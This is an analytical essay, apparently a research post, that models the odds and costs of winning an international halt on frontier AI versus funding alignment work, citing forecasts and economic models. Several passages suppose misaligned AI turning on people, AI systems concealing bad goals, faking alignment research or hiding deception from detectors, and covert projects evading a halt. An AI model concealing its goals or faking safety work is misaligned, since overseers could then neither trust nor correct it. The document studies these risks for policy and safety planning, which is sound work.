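The political climate is also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (IGCC, *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why Washington and Beijing are both investing heavily in it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but urges American negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". Miotti himself concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation.

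President Trump told a technology conference in September 2026 that fears of a robot takeover were a "hoax", according to The Indian Express. His term ends in January 2029. *AI 2040* puts the decisive choice in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that timeline, a halt might come too late unless advocates persuade Trump to support it.

### What changed in 2026, and whether it concerns a halt

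Several developments in 2026 look like movement towards a halt. Most of them concern pacing.

In July over a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo found this "really encouraging" and summed up the message as "How about not plan D?" That message is a fair description of pacing, since any plan slower than plan D would satisfy it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and said explicitly that he did not mean stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

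Support for an actual halt comes from different people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban on superintelligence. He also cites a late 2025 statement that called for a prohibition and drew supporters ranging from Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The coalition is broad but includes neither the White House nor the Chinese leadership.

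Public opinion is harder to use in estimating p. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but a person can hold that view and want only safety testing. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post that collects signs of growing concern, concludes that "a pause or slowing" is relatively likely. Slowing may well be likely even if a pause is not, so this conclusion can't be used to estimate p.

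So far, the US–China talks are about neither. Before the September 2026 round, the Center for American Progress wrote that no one should expect a treaty from it, and urged the two governments to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one or two years, and notes that China still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American evaluations remain voluntary and incomplete. Countries that cannot yet assess models at home are not ready to inspect each other's. The talks still create a channel leaders could use in an emergency.

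Pacing could still make a halt more likely. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress. Some pacing rules could themselves become a halt. Rodriguez describes a checkpoint system in which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability must prove that it can control the model before making it stronger. If no company could supply the proof, everyone under the rule would have to stop. But a modest speed limit might satisfy the two thirds of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, and leave nobody pressing for more. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so the events of 2026 justify a smaller increase in p than the headlines suggest. Kokotajlo's three-point increase for Plan A after the Hugging Face incident seems about the right size.

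### Three ways effort could turn into halt odds

Two people who agree that p is 10 percent can still disagree about what another year of campaigning would do if they hold different views of how a halt would come about.

In the simplest model, each newspaper article or meeting with a legislator makes a halt slightly more likely, and the next hundred person-years of work add as much as the last hundred did. If each hundred person-years raises the probability of a halt by 0.1 percentage points and the survival gap is 0.45, the overall probability of survival rises by 0.045 percentage points.

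In the threshold picture, work achieves nothing until enough of it has accumulated. Half a verification system cannot verify anything, and 60 Senate votes cannot ratify a treaty that needs 67. Suppose a verification system needs 500 more years of work and would add 0.5 of a point to p on completion. The average gain per year is the same as in the steady case, but the first 400 years add nothing unless someone supplies the last 100. Once the first 400 are done, each remaining year is worth five times as much as a year in the steady case. A donor considering such a project should ask how close it is to completion and who else will pay.

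Usually nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 500 years of work, each hundred years of work has a one in five chance of crossing it. The expected gain is then 0.1 of a point, the same as in the steady picture. So the two pictures lead to different advice only for people who have some idea where the threshold is.

In the third picture, a halt needs a triggering incident. The Harrises expect a deadly one, such as a month-long power failure that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They expect Trump to negotiate directly with President Xi Jinping afterwards, and want enforcement tools ready by then. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly attributes major turning points in the control of new technologies to events that shocked governments rather than to years of debate, citing the nuclear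 test ban that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

If a halt is possible only after an incident, then:

p = q × r

Here q is the probability that a sufficiently shocking incident happens in time, and r is the probability of a halt given that incident. With q = 0.25 and r = 0.40, p is again 10 percent. A hundred years of work that adds 0.1 of a point to r adds only 0.025 of a point to p, because in three cases out of four the incident doesn't happen in time and the work goes unused.

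| How effort works | Points the next 100 years add to p | Points added to overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Threshold, 500 years away, nobody else contributing | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, last 100 years of work remaining | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Incident needed, same effect on r | 0.025 | 0.011 |

The last row may understate the value of preparation. Frightened leaders have little time and tend to use whatever plan is available, so a finished treaty text and tested inspection equipment might raise r far more than they would in quiet times. If a hundred years of work added a full point to r, p would rise by 0.25 of a point, more than in the steady case. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued similarly that the political will does not exist now, but that its sudden appearance is one of the most likely ways of getting lucky, and that people should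 put most of their energy into having a plan ready for that moment.

Expecting a halt to follow an incident also affects which kinds of advocacy are worth funding. After an accident that killed a great many people, much of the persuasion that publicity campaigns now provide would be unnecessary, but nobody could write a verification protocol within a week. Advocates who expect this sequence should spend more on drafting and engineering, and perhaps keep some money in reserve that they can give to fallback work if no incident comes.

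Some evidence weighs against relying on incidents to prompt a halt. On a Metaculus question in the same series as the treaty forecast, forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. An accident might also prompt the wrong response, such as a military takeover of the leading laboratories, or involve a system so capable that a halt would come too late.

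All three pictures assume that effort now does not reduce what is possible later. Some people who favour a pause in principle want to save it for the last moment, because they think there is a limited amount of "pausing credit" that an early campaign would use up. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes this theory. If the theory were right, winning a brief pause this year could lower p, and a could be negative. The steady picture instead favours early work, which is as good as late work and has longer to take effect.

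### What a point of halt odds might cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what it costs to raise the odds of a halt by a point. The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs, and assumes that:

- A campaign spends an extra $200 million over four years. At $200,000 for a year of skilled work, overheads included, this buys 1,000 years of work.
- There is a 20 percent chance that leaders in Washington and Beijing consider a halt seriously enough, and soon enough, for outside work to affect the result. Otherwise the campaign achieves nothing.
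- If leaders do consider a halt, the campaign adds 10 percentage points to the chance that they adopt one in time.
- Half of the halts they adopt go on to hold, and those that collapse do no extra harm.
- Other campaigners do not cut their spending because of the new money, and opponents do not increase theirs.

The campaign then adds 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01 to p, or one percentage point for $200 million. With a survival gap of 0.45, raising overall survival by one point costs about $444 million. A single year of work adds only 0.001 points to p, a hundredth of the 0.1 points that earlier examples used for convenience. But a similar correction might apply to fallback work, and the comparison depends only on the ratio of the two effects. Since the break-even ratio is 2, $200 million would do more good in fallback work if it could raise fallback survival by more than half a point.

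The inputs are very uncertain. If the chance of serious consideration is 5 percent, the campaign's effect 2 points and the chance of a halt holding 25 percent, the price of a point of p rises to $8 billion. If the three inputs are 40 percent, 20 points and 75 percent, it drops to about $33 million. Both sets of inputs are defensible, yet the prices differ by a factor of 240. The assumption about opponents is probably the most optimistic, since a serious campaign would threaten some of the richest companies in the world, and they could easily outspend it.

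Of the three inputs, the campaign's effect (10 points) contributes the widest range. It is also the input for which earlier campaigns should provide evidence.

### What past campaigns achieved

Governments have banned or restricted dangerous technologies many times. Supporters of a halt usually cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, uses these examples to show that states have done things similar to each part of the proposal, but warns against concluding that the whole would be normal. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, for example, would restrict both the scale of training and certain kinds of research, and would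 rely heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a weaker precedent for an AI halt than it looks, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and offered everyone else help with civilian nuclear power, whereas a halt would require the leading countries to stop. But Kokotajlo points out that a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner or make a president into a dictator, while advanced AI might do both. The leading countries therefore have a selfish reason to stop that they never had with nuclear weapons, provided they believe the danger is real.

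*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes research moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans in law. The short-lived ones include the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. An estimate of p based on these cases should consider how long each moratorium lasted as well as how many there were, because a halt must last for years and a moratorium like the one in 1974 would not qualify. The essay opposes an indefinite pause but argues that campaigning for one could make it more likely.

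The test ban after the Cuban Missile Crisis was a partial success of another kind. It ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but underground testing and the arms race continued. By the standard used here, it was closer to pacing than to a halt. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement offered a more drastic precedent, the United States' ban on alcohol. That ban followed decades of campaigning, took a constitutional amendment, and lasted 13 years. It shows that American politics can produce a sweeping ban on something popular and profitable, but also that such a ban can be reversed.

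These cases don't show how much the campaigners contributed. Finding out would require comparing them with similar technologies for which nobody campaigned or a campaign failed, and lists of precedents leave out the failures. The successes may also have been easy cases. Governments gave up biological weapons that their generals did not much want, and industry could replace the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. AI, by contrast, is very valuable to the companies and governments that would have to stop developing it.

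Campaigns about AI itself are more relevant but too recent to have finished. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, and over 25,000 people signed it within five weeks. But the companies did not pause, and forecasters at a workshop that Metaculus ran with the institute were pessimistic about a treaty that included the United States and China. The letter may have made later demands respectable, but nobody has measured that effect. Enlisting 150 lawmakers is a more substantial achievement for an organisation as small as ControlAI, though they sit in countries that do not control the leading laboratories.

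The Harrises' experience suggests that early advice about what advocacy can do deserves some scepticism. Jeremie Harris says that in 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told the brothers not to brief the US government. They feared that officials would hear only that powerful AI was possible, ignore the risks and start a crash programme to build it. The brothers tried a few low-level conversations anyway. Officials mostly replied that the scenario sounded far-fetched but would be worrying if the trend continued. The government later commissioned the brothers' assessment, which they published in March 2024. Their work changed what some officials believed with very few resources, but the Harrises still do not expect a treaty unless a disaster prompts one.

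## Survival without a halt and what fallback work adds

F is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if campaigners do not win a halt. Its level determines the size of the survival gap, and its slope, b, is the number of points that another year of fallback work adds to F. Forecasters have published many estimates relevant to the level of F but very few relevant to its slope.

### How F differs from survival on present trends

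A forecast of survival on present trends usually averages over every future that the forecaster thinks possible, including some with a halt. Taking out the contribution of those futures gives:

F = (V − pH)/(1 − p)

In the base case, the overall forecast V is 0.445 and F is 0.40, so using V for F would overestimate F by 4.5 percentage points.

Futures without a halt may also be worse than average. Scott Alexander explains why in *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts he published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in June 2026. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in time, by which he means closely monitored slow progress more than a complete stop. He thinks such a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone fairly well anyway, because slow AI progress gives both diplomats and alignment researchers more time, and an early accident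 can warn them both. The absence of a pause therefore suggests slightly worse odds, and Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe without one a few points above the 20 percent he gave before he thought a pause was realistic.

The size of this effect depends on p. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that the chance of surviving without a halt is 20 percent if progress is fast and 60 percent if it is slow. The plain average is 40 percent. If the chance of a halt is 5 percent in the fast world and 15 percent in the slow one, p is 10 percent and F is 38.9 percent. If the chance of a halt is instead 20 percent in the fast world and 60 percent in the slow one, p is 40 percent and F falls to 33.3 percent. In general, F equals the plain average minus C/(1 − p), where C is the covariance, across the possible worlds, between the chance of a halt and the chance of surviving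 without one.

A halt might instead fail to happen because AI had given little cause for alarm, but that would be only weak evidence of safety, since an AI system that conceals bad goals alarms nobody. A lack of time, by contrast, hurts both diplomacy and alignment research. Apart from any effect of a failed campaign, F is therefore probably a little lower than the probability of survival on present trends.

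### Published estimates

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is among the gloomier ones. In the interview from late July 2026 that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he said that AIs were more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He expects that researchers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to restart training with a different design, and that safe methods will take extra time or computing power. He thinks all this would probably take more than a few months, and perhaps more than a decade if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years.

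His organisation, the AI Futures Project, gave more precise numbers soon afterwards in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggested that at full speed, the period between AI that automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything might carry a 75 percent risk of irreversible takeover. American regulation that capped each company's risk might reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the US. The organisation offered these figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

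Alexander is more hopeful. He puts the chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity would want to do so at 50 percent if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, and at 20 percent with their current level of effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites other low figures. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent.

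| Forecaster | Condition | Chance of catastrophe | Implied F |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Full speed | 75% | 0.25 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | US cap on company risk | 40% | 0.60 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Current conditions | Over 50% | Below 0.50 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | As fast as possible | 50% | 0.50 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | Commercial incentives only | 50% | 0.50 |
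| Alexander, June 2026 | Current safety effort | 20% | 0.80 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Any, by 2100 | 25% | 0.75 |
| AI researchers, median | Any | 5–10% | 0.90–0.95 |

The last two rows include futures with a halt, so they overstate F slightly. The estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about how carefully companies would behave, and F should be an average across those possibilities. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's two figures and thought full speed and a risk cap equally likely would have an F of 0.425, close to the base case.

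The definition of catastrophe matters nearly as much. Alexander's 20 percent covers only AIs that want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a brutal regime or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Counting those outcomes as catastrophes lowers his F from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. With H at 0.85, the linear break-even ratio drops from 18 to about 3, although the wider definition would probably lower H too.

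### How much effort can change F

Alexander also gives something close to a slope. He thinks a really good alignment team, with years to work and plenty of computing power, would lower the chance of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought.

The hypothetical campaign that raised the odds of a halt by one point for $200 million does as much good as raising F by half a point. At that rate, raising F by the full 20 points would be worth $8 billion. If donors could turn neglected teams into excellent ones for less than that, fallback work would be a better use of their money than the campaign.

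Donors cannot buy all of that difference, however. Much of it depends on having years to work and a company willing to listen, and an outside grant does little to provide either. The first few points may also be much cheaper than the last few, since a neglected team probably has obvious work left to do.

### Easy, middling and hopeless worlds

The value of fallback work depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. If alignment is easy, companies will probably solve it with little help. If it is so hard that nobody could solve it in the time available, extra work achieves almost nothing. Fallback work is most useful between these extremes, where success is possible but not assured.

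Alexander's reasons for optimism and pessimism give some idea of these worlds. In an easy one, AI systems that companies train to behave decently turn out to be decent, much as current language models seem friendly. In a middling one, which he considers most likely, AIs that do research as well as top humans develop ways to detect deception inside other AI systems. Some of those systems get better at hiding it, but the detection methods prevail. In a hopeless world, AI systems might learn to fake alignment research before any of them could solve alignment.

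Suppose that someone gives the hopeless world a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each, and that a large research programme has these effects:

| World | Probability | Survival before | Survival after | Contribution to average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 96% | 97% | 0.25 points |
| Middling | 25% | 60% | 72% | 3.00 points |
| Hopeless | 50% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Average | | 40% | 43.25% | 3.25 points |

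The programme raises F by 3.25 points even though the most likely world is hopeless. Nearly all of the gain comes from a world that this person thinks is only 25 percent likely. With p at 0.10, a campaign would have to raise the chance of a halt by 6.5 points to do as much good. Someone who planned only for the most likely world would wrongly conclude that the programme was useless.

The log-odds version of the model produces the same pattern. The same small increase in the log-odds of survival raises the probability of survival about 12 times as much in the middling world as in the hopeless one, and about six times as much as in the easy one.

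Greater confidence that the situation is hopeless sharply reduces what a campaign has to achieve to match the programme. If the hopeless world has a 90 percent chance and the others 5 percent each, F is 9.6 percent and the programme adds 0.65 percentage points. A campaign could match that by raising the probability of a halt by about 0.8 percentage points. This requirement is lower by a factor of eight, partly because the programme does less and partly because a halt would save more. Two people who both expect alignment to fail can therefore disagree about what to work on if one is much surer of it.

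A world's difficulty also depends on how much time researchers have. A problem that takes five years to solve may be moderately hard under a long slowdown and hopeless in an 18-month race. Kokotajlo's belief that alignment is probably solvable with enough time is therefore compatible with a low slope for F.

### The case for technical work when alignment looks hard

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defends continued technical work on these grounds. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, but the essay, published in March, gives his own views. He distinguishes three requirements for developing AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI without disaster, risk evaluation is the ability to measure the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to slow or steer development when safety demands it.

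Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, including ambitious international agreements. He rejects only the claim that people worried about AI should give up on alignment and work almost exclusively on a ban. He thinks technical work could make a real difference in several plausible futures, some with substantial restraint and some without, so focusing solely on a ban would forgo many chances of survival.

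Carlsmith's argument also depends on doubts about how long restraint can last. Algorithms improve, and secret research on them is much harder for governments to detect than large data centres. At recent rates of improvement, a rogue project with a tenth of the computing power of a leading project that has paused could catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith admits a pause would probably slow such progress, but he still thinks a halt of a few years is more realistic than one of several decades. If so, somebody will need workable alignment methods fairly soon whether or not there is a halt. He puts the most weight on making AI systems safe enough to do alignment research themselves, because human researchers are too few and too slow.

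The strongest reply comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Carlsmith quotes. They think that people at their present level of intelligence should not be attempting technical alignment at all. A ban should come first, and then a long effort to make some humans much cleverer, so clever that they "never optimistically believe some plan will work when it won't". Ordinary researchers, on this view, will produce methods that look sound and fail on the first system powerful enough to matter, and nobody gets a second attempt. Their work may even lower F, because reassuring results encourage companies to go ahead and some alignment research also makes AI more capable. (Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into what happens inside AI models, so his position may be less absolute than this.)

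Carlsmith concedes that concentrating on a ban makes more sense for anyone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity. In the three-world example, such a person gives the hopeless world nearly all the probability and expects fallback work to do nothing in the other worlds. But the same confidence also makes campaigning harder to justify. If survival requires a ban of several decades, a five-year halt saves few people, and the relevant odds are those of a much longer ban, which are surely lower. The case for concentrating on a ban is therefore strongest for someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible for present-day humans but a very long ban is achievable. People who think alignment is nearly impossible and expect any halt to collapse within a decade have little reason to be hopeful about either kind of work.

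Carlsmith also points out that showing that one approach will probably fail does not show that another would help more.

### Two models of safety research

In two economic models published in November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safety research could reduce the danger. Each model concerns a single regulated laboratory with a rival about a year behind, so the results are relevant to survival without a halt.

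In both models the laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its starting point is an AI that fully automates coding. At full speed it reaches AI that beats top experts 18 months later, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces the danger of every later system:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

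The hazard halves each time S grows by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−T), where T is the sum of the monthly hazards.

Nobody has measured how fast research adds to S. Gan infers the rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that each month of safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Both models' encouraging results depend on this figure, which rests on an illustrative judgement.

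*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concerns a regulator who wants to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let the rival overtake. The regulator has to fix the rule before learning how productive safety research is, so both promises must hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out, rather than on average.

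Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the delay limit.

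At 69 percent or more of the fitted productivity, Gan finds a rule that does keep them. The laboratory does nothing but safety research for a year and then retraces its usual path of development. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so retracing the path at first takes an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

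Gan's results differ from the view of the AI Futures Project, which would rather slow down late, as in Plan A, partly because the danger is greatest then. In Gan's main case, a year of extra safety research does the most good at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, because early knowledge protects everyone from every later system. A late start does much better only if research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge stops applying to stronger systems. The best starting point then moves to the tenth month. For donors, the choice between funding alignment research now or later therefore depends partly on whether today's results will still apply to the systems that matter.

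In the second model, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead looks for the division of computing power that minimises total hazard, given a limit on customers' loss of service and the same 12-month deadline. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If customers give up the computing power and the laboratory does more of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting chance is lower.

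The laboratory could take the computing power from capability research instead. Each unit taken from there cuts about 25 percent more hazard, because slower development also gives safety researchers more time. But customers wait longer for better systems. Taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all computing power once development is complete. At the main limit, however, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the final risk by less than one point.

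Unknown productivity matters less here than in the first model. A regulator who has to fix the shares in advance loses little in the cases Gan tested, unless safety research also speeds up capability research. The regulator is trying to do as well as possible, which does not require a guarantee.

Donors are in a similar position. Suppose research is equally likely to have the fitted productivity or to achieve nothing, and the starting risk is 75 percent either way. No regulator could promise to stay below the ceiling. But the second model's rule would raise F from 0.25 to 0.49 if research worked and leave it unchanged otherwise, an average gain of 12 percentage points.

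The two starting risks also show a pattern like that of the three worlds, with F rising by 24 points from 0.25 but only 11 points from 0.75. Cutting total hazard in the same proportion would raise survival from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and from 95 percent to about 97 percent. Survival improves even in the most dangerous world because research still works there. A world is hopeless only if the danger is great and research is also unproductive.

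Each additional dollar spent on safety achieves less as the budget grows. Gan assumes that doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and that devoting all computing power to safety would less than triple the speed of learning. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that the danger ends when development is complete. If either of these assumptions fails, the gains are smaller.

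### Who has to cooperate

Many fallback plans require somebody powerful to behave well. Redwood Research's plan for Magma, an imaginary developer, requires a leading company that cares about catastrophe and will make sacrifices to avoid it. Plan C, an example of what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", requires a lead as well as good intentions. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months, and a company's lead over its American rivals may be shorter. Theft could also eliminate a lead, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from other states' intelligence services.

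A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for whoever stays in. This takes even more willingness, and it helps only if the remaining companies use the results.

Other plans need a government but no foreign partner. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start slowing its own companies now, with little preparation. One option would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. They would have to publish the safety work, so a company that tried to pass off capability research as safety would be giving it to its competitors. For comparison, Anthropic spent about 6 percent of its research computing power on safety in one week of 2026, according to figures that Gan cites. A second option would ban companies from using their newest models for AI research until nine months after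 training. Winning rules like these also takes campaigning, but that campaigning counts as fallback work here because AI development would continue.

Work that needs little cooperation has to be quick and easy to use. A company in a hurry might adopt a better test for deception if it took an afternoon to run and also caught ordinary faults, but it would probably refuse a method that doubled training time. Researchers who want to help even when companies are careless should therefore try to make safe methods quicker and easier to use, as well as invent new ones. Published research of this kind does not depend on which company leads.

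A plan's average effect on F is its effect when people cooperate, multiplied by the chance that they do. A detailed plan for a responsible AI company might add 10 percentage points to survival if such a company were in the lead. If that happens in 15 percent of the futures without a halt, the plan adds 1.5 points to F. A cheap method that adds only 2 points when used would raise F slightly more, by 1.6 points, if companies adopted it in 80 percent of those futures. If the AI Futures Project is right that a well-run cap on risk would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent, even a 10 percent chance of getting one adds 3.5 points.

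People who reject a halt as politically unrealistic should apply the same test to their own plans. A company giving up most of its lead, with investors and rivals watching, may be nearly as unlikely as a treaty.

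## What a halt is worth once won

Winning a halt would not by itself make anyone safe. Governments might lift it too soon, somebody might evade it, or it might run its full course and leave the alignment problem unsolved. Halt survival (H) is therefore below 1, even in the estimates of people who campaign for a halt.

The base case took H = 0.85 from Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which is a 17 percent risk with one bullet in six chambers. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

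An older estimate is much less favourable to short halts. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. On those figures, a ten-year halt gives H = 0.60 and a survival gap of only 0.10, and H takes 35 years to reach 0.85. McAleese called the numbers very uncertain, and far more people work on alignment now than in 2022. But the estimate shows that H depends on how long the halt lasts and how fast research goes during it.

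### How long a halt lasts and how long the research takes

A halt that collapses within months counts as no halt, so its effects belong in F. One that lasts for years and then fails has met the definition, and whatever follows belongs in H. A simple way to split H into parts is:

H = (1 − x)[sG + (1 − s)R]

- x is the chance that someone evades the halt and causes a catastrophe while it lasts.
- s is the chance that researchers solve alignment before the halt ends.
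- G is the chance of survival afterwards if they do.
- R is the chance of survival afterwards if they do not.

With x = 0.04, s = 0.80, G = 0.98 and R = 0.50, H comes to 0.85. These inputs are invented, and many other combinations would give the same value of H.

R can be higher than the base-case F of 0.40 because a failed halt may leave useful research behind, or because governments may halt again. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing once would greatly increase the chance of pausing later. If a second halt were as good as the first and had a 22 percent chance of happening, that alone would raise R from 0.40 to 0.50. If people decided the first halt had been pointless, a second would be less likely and R would be lower.

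The most important input is s. Suppose that a halt has the same chance of ending in every year, and that researchers have the same chance of finishing in every year. Then:

s = average length of halt / (average length of halt + average research time)

For s to be 0.80, halts must last on average four times as long as the research takes. The table sets F at 0.40 and keeps the other inputs fixed.

| Average length of halt | Average research time | s | H | Survival gap |
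|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 10 years | 80% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 20 years | 10 years | 67% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10 years | 10 years | 50% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 33% | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The AI Futures Project fears that a strict halt would collapse within about a decade, before human researchers had finished, and the last row is close to that case. The survival gap there is about half its base value, and the break-even ratio nearly doubles, from 2 to 3.9. Plan A is meant to avoid this by shortening the research instead of lengthening the halt. If trustworthy AI systems cut the average research time to two and a half years, a ten-year pause would be as good as the 40-year halt in the first row.

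The assumption that yearly chances stay constant is crude. A halt might become more secure with age, as institutions form to support it, or less secure as chips get cheaper.

People also disagree about what a very long halt would be for. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that the extra decades should go to making people more intelligent, since alignment may be far beyond our current abilities. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence is almost impossible within 30 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might use their abilities to race faster. This author puts more hope in plainer improvements, such as reliable lie detectors, better public reasoning about AI, and rules that make developers prove their systems safe. If the author is right, extending a halt from 20 years to 40 helps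 mainly by giving ordinary research more time.

### Evasion, stockpiled computing power and better algorithms

Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects under Plan A. The argument is good when applied to Plan A, in which the open projects keep advancing until 2035, but weaker when applied to a strict halt, because the open projects then stand still and a covert one can overtake them by making some progress. So x is probably higher under a strict halt of the same length, although the covert project would also start from weaker systems. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* guesses that the computing power governments can track is about 100 times the amount they can never track, which suggests that a covert project would at least be slow.

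Computing power that accumulates during the halt could lower R. Kokotajlo warns that a race could resume with 10 or 100 times as much of it, in which case R might be 0.30 instead of 0.50. This would lower H from 0.85 to 0.81 in the first row of the table, but from 0.63 to 0.51 in the last row. *AI 2040*'s proposal to destroy new data centres if the deal breaks down is therefore worth three times as much to someone who expects the halt to end with the problem unsolved.

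Destroying chips does not remove the knowledge of how to build AI. Another reader of the announcement worried that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted to limit advanced AI research to people with security clearances. A third participant pointed out that the US and Chinese governments would then both have such an algorithm and could each run it in secret. The project was open to stricter limits if there were political will, but said that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A instead requires developers to publish their research, which helps safety researchers and exposes dangerous practices but also helps anyone who is cheating.

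One participant preferred to let algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of computing power, which they thought would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Compared with Plan A, this would leave less hardware to destroy if the agreement failed, but more knowledge that nobody could take back. Neither arrangement clearly gives a higher R.

### Fallback research during a halt

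Alignment research done before a halt remains useful during it. If a year of fallback work adds c points to H as well as b points to F, its value is:

b(1 − p) + cp

With p = 0.10 and c equal to b, the second term adds a ninth to the value of fallback work and raises the break-even ratio from 2 to 2.2. The correction is much larger for someone who thinks a halt is more likely. At Scott Alexander's 40 percent, the second term raises the ratio from 1.3 to 2.2. The result is 2.2 in both cases because, when c equals b, the ratio is 1/(H − F) whatever p is.

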